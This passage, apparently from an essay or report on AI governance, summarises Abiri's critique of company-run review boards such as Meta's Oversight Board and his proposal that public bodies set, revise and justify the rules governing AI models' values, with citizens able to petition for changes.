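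The best-known company-run forum is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on social media. It has a charter and publishes reasoned opinions. Abiri thinks such bodies can make a company's decisions less arbitrary, but he reports criticism that the board depends on Meta for its independence, for data and for action on its rulings. He adds that a fair appeal can at most justify how a company applies its rules, not the company's right to make them. An AI developer that set up a similar board for its model's values would face the same objection.

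Abiri proposes instead that a legislature, regulator or other public body adopt the rules, revise them at set times and publish its reasons. People could petition for changes, and the body would have to respond. He suggests that models used worldwide could follow a common set of rules with local additions, since few people would accept one global settlement. Citizens could then seek changes without depending on a company's goodwill. The hunters would still be outsiders if the funding states' parliaments wrote the rules, so they would need a right to petition those parliaments without being citizens.
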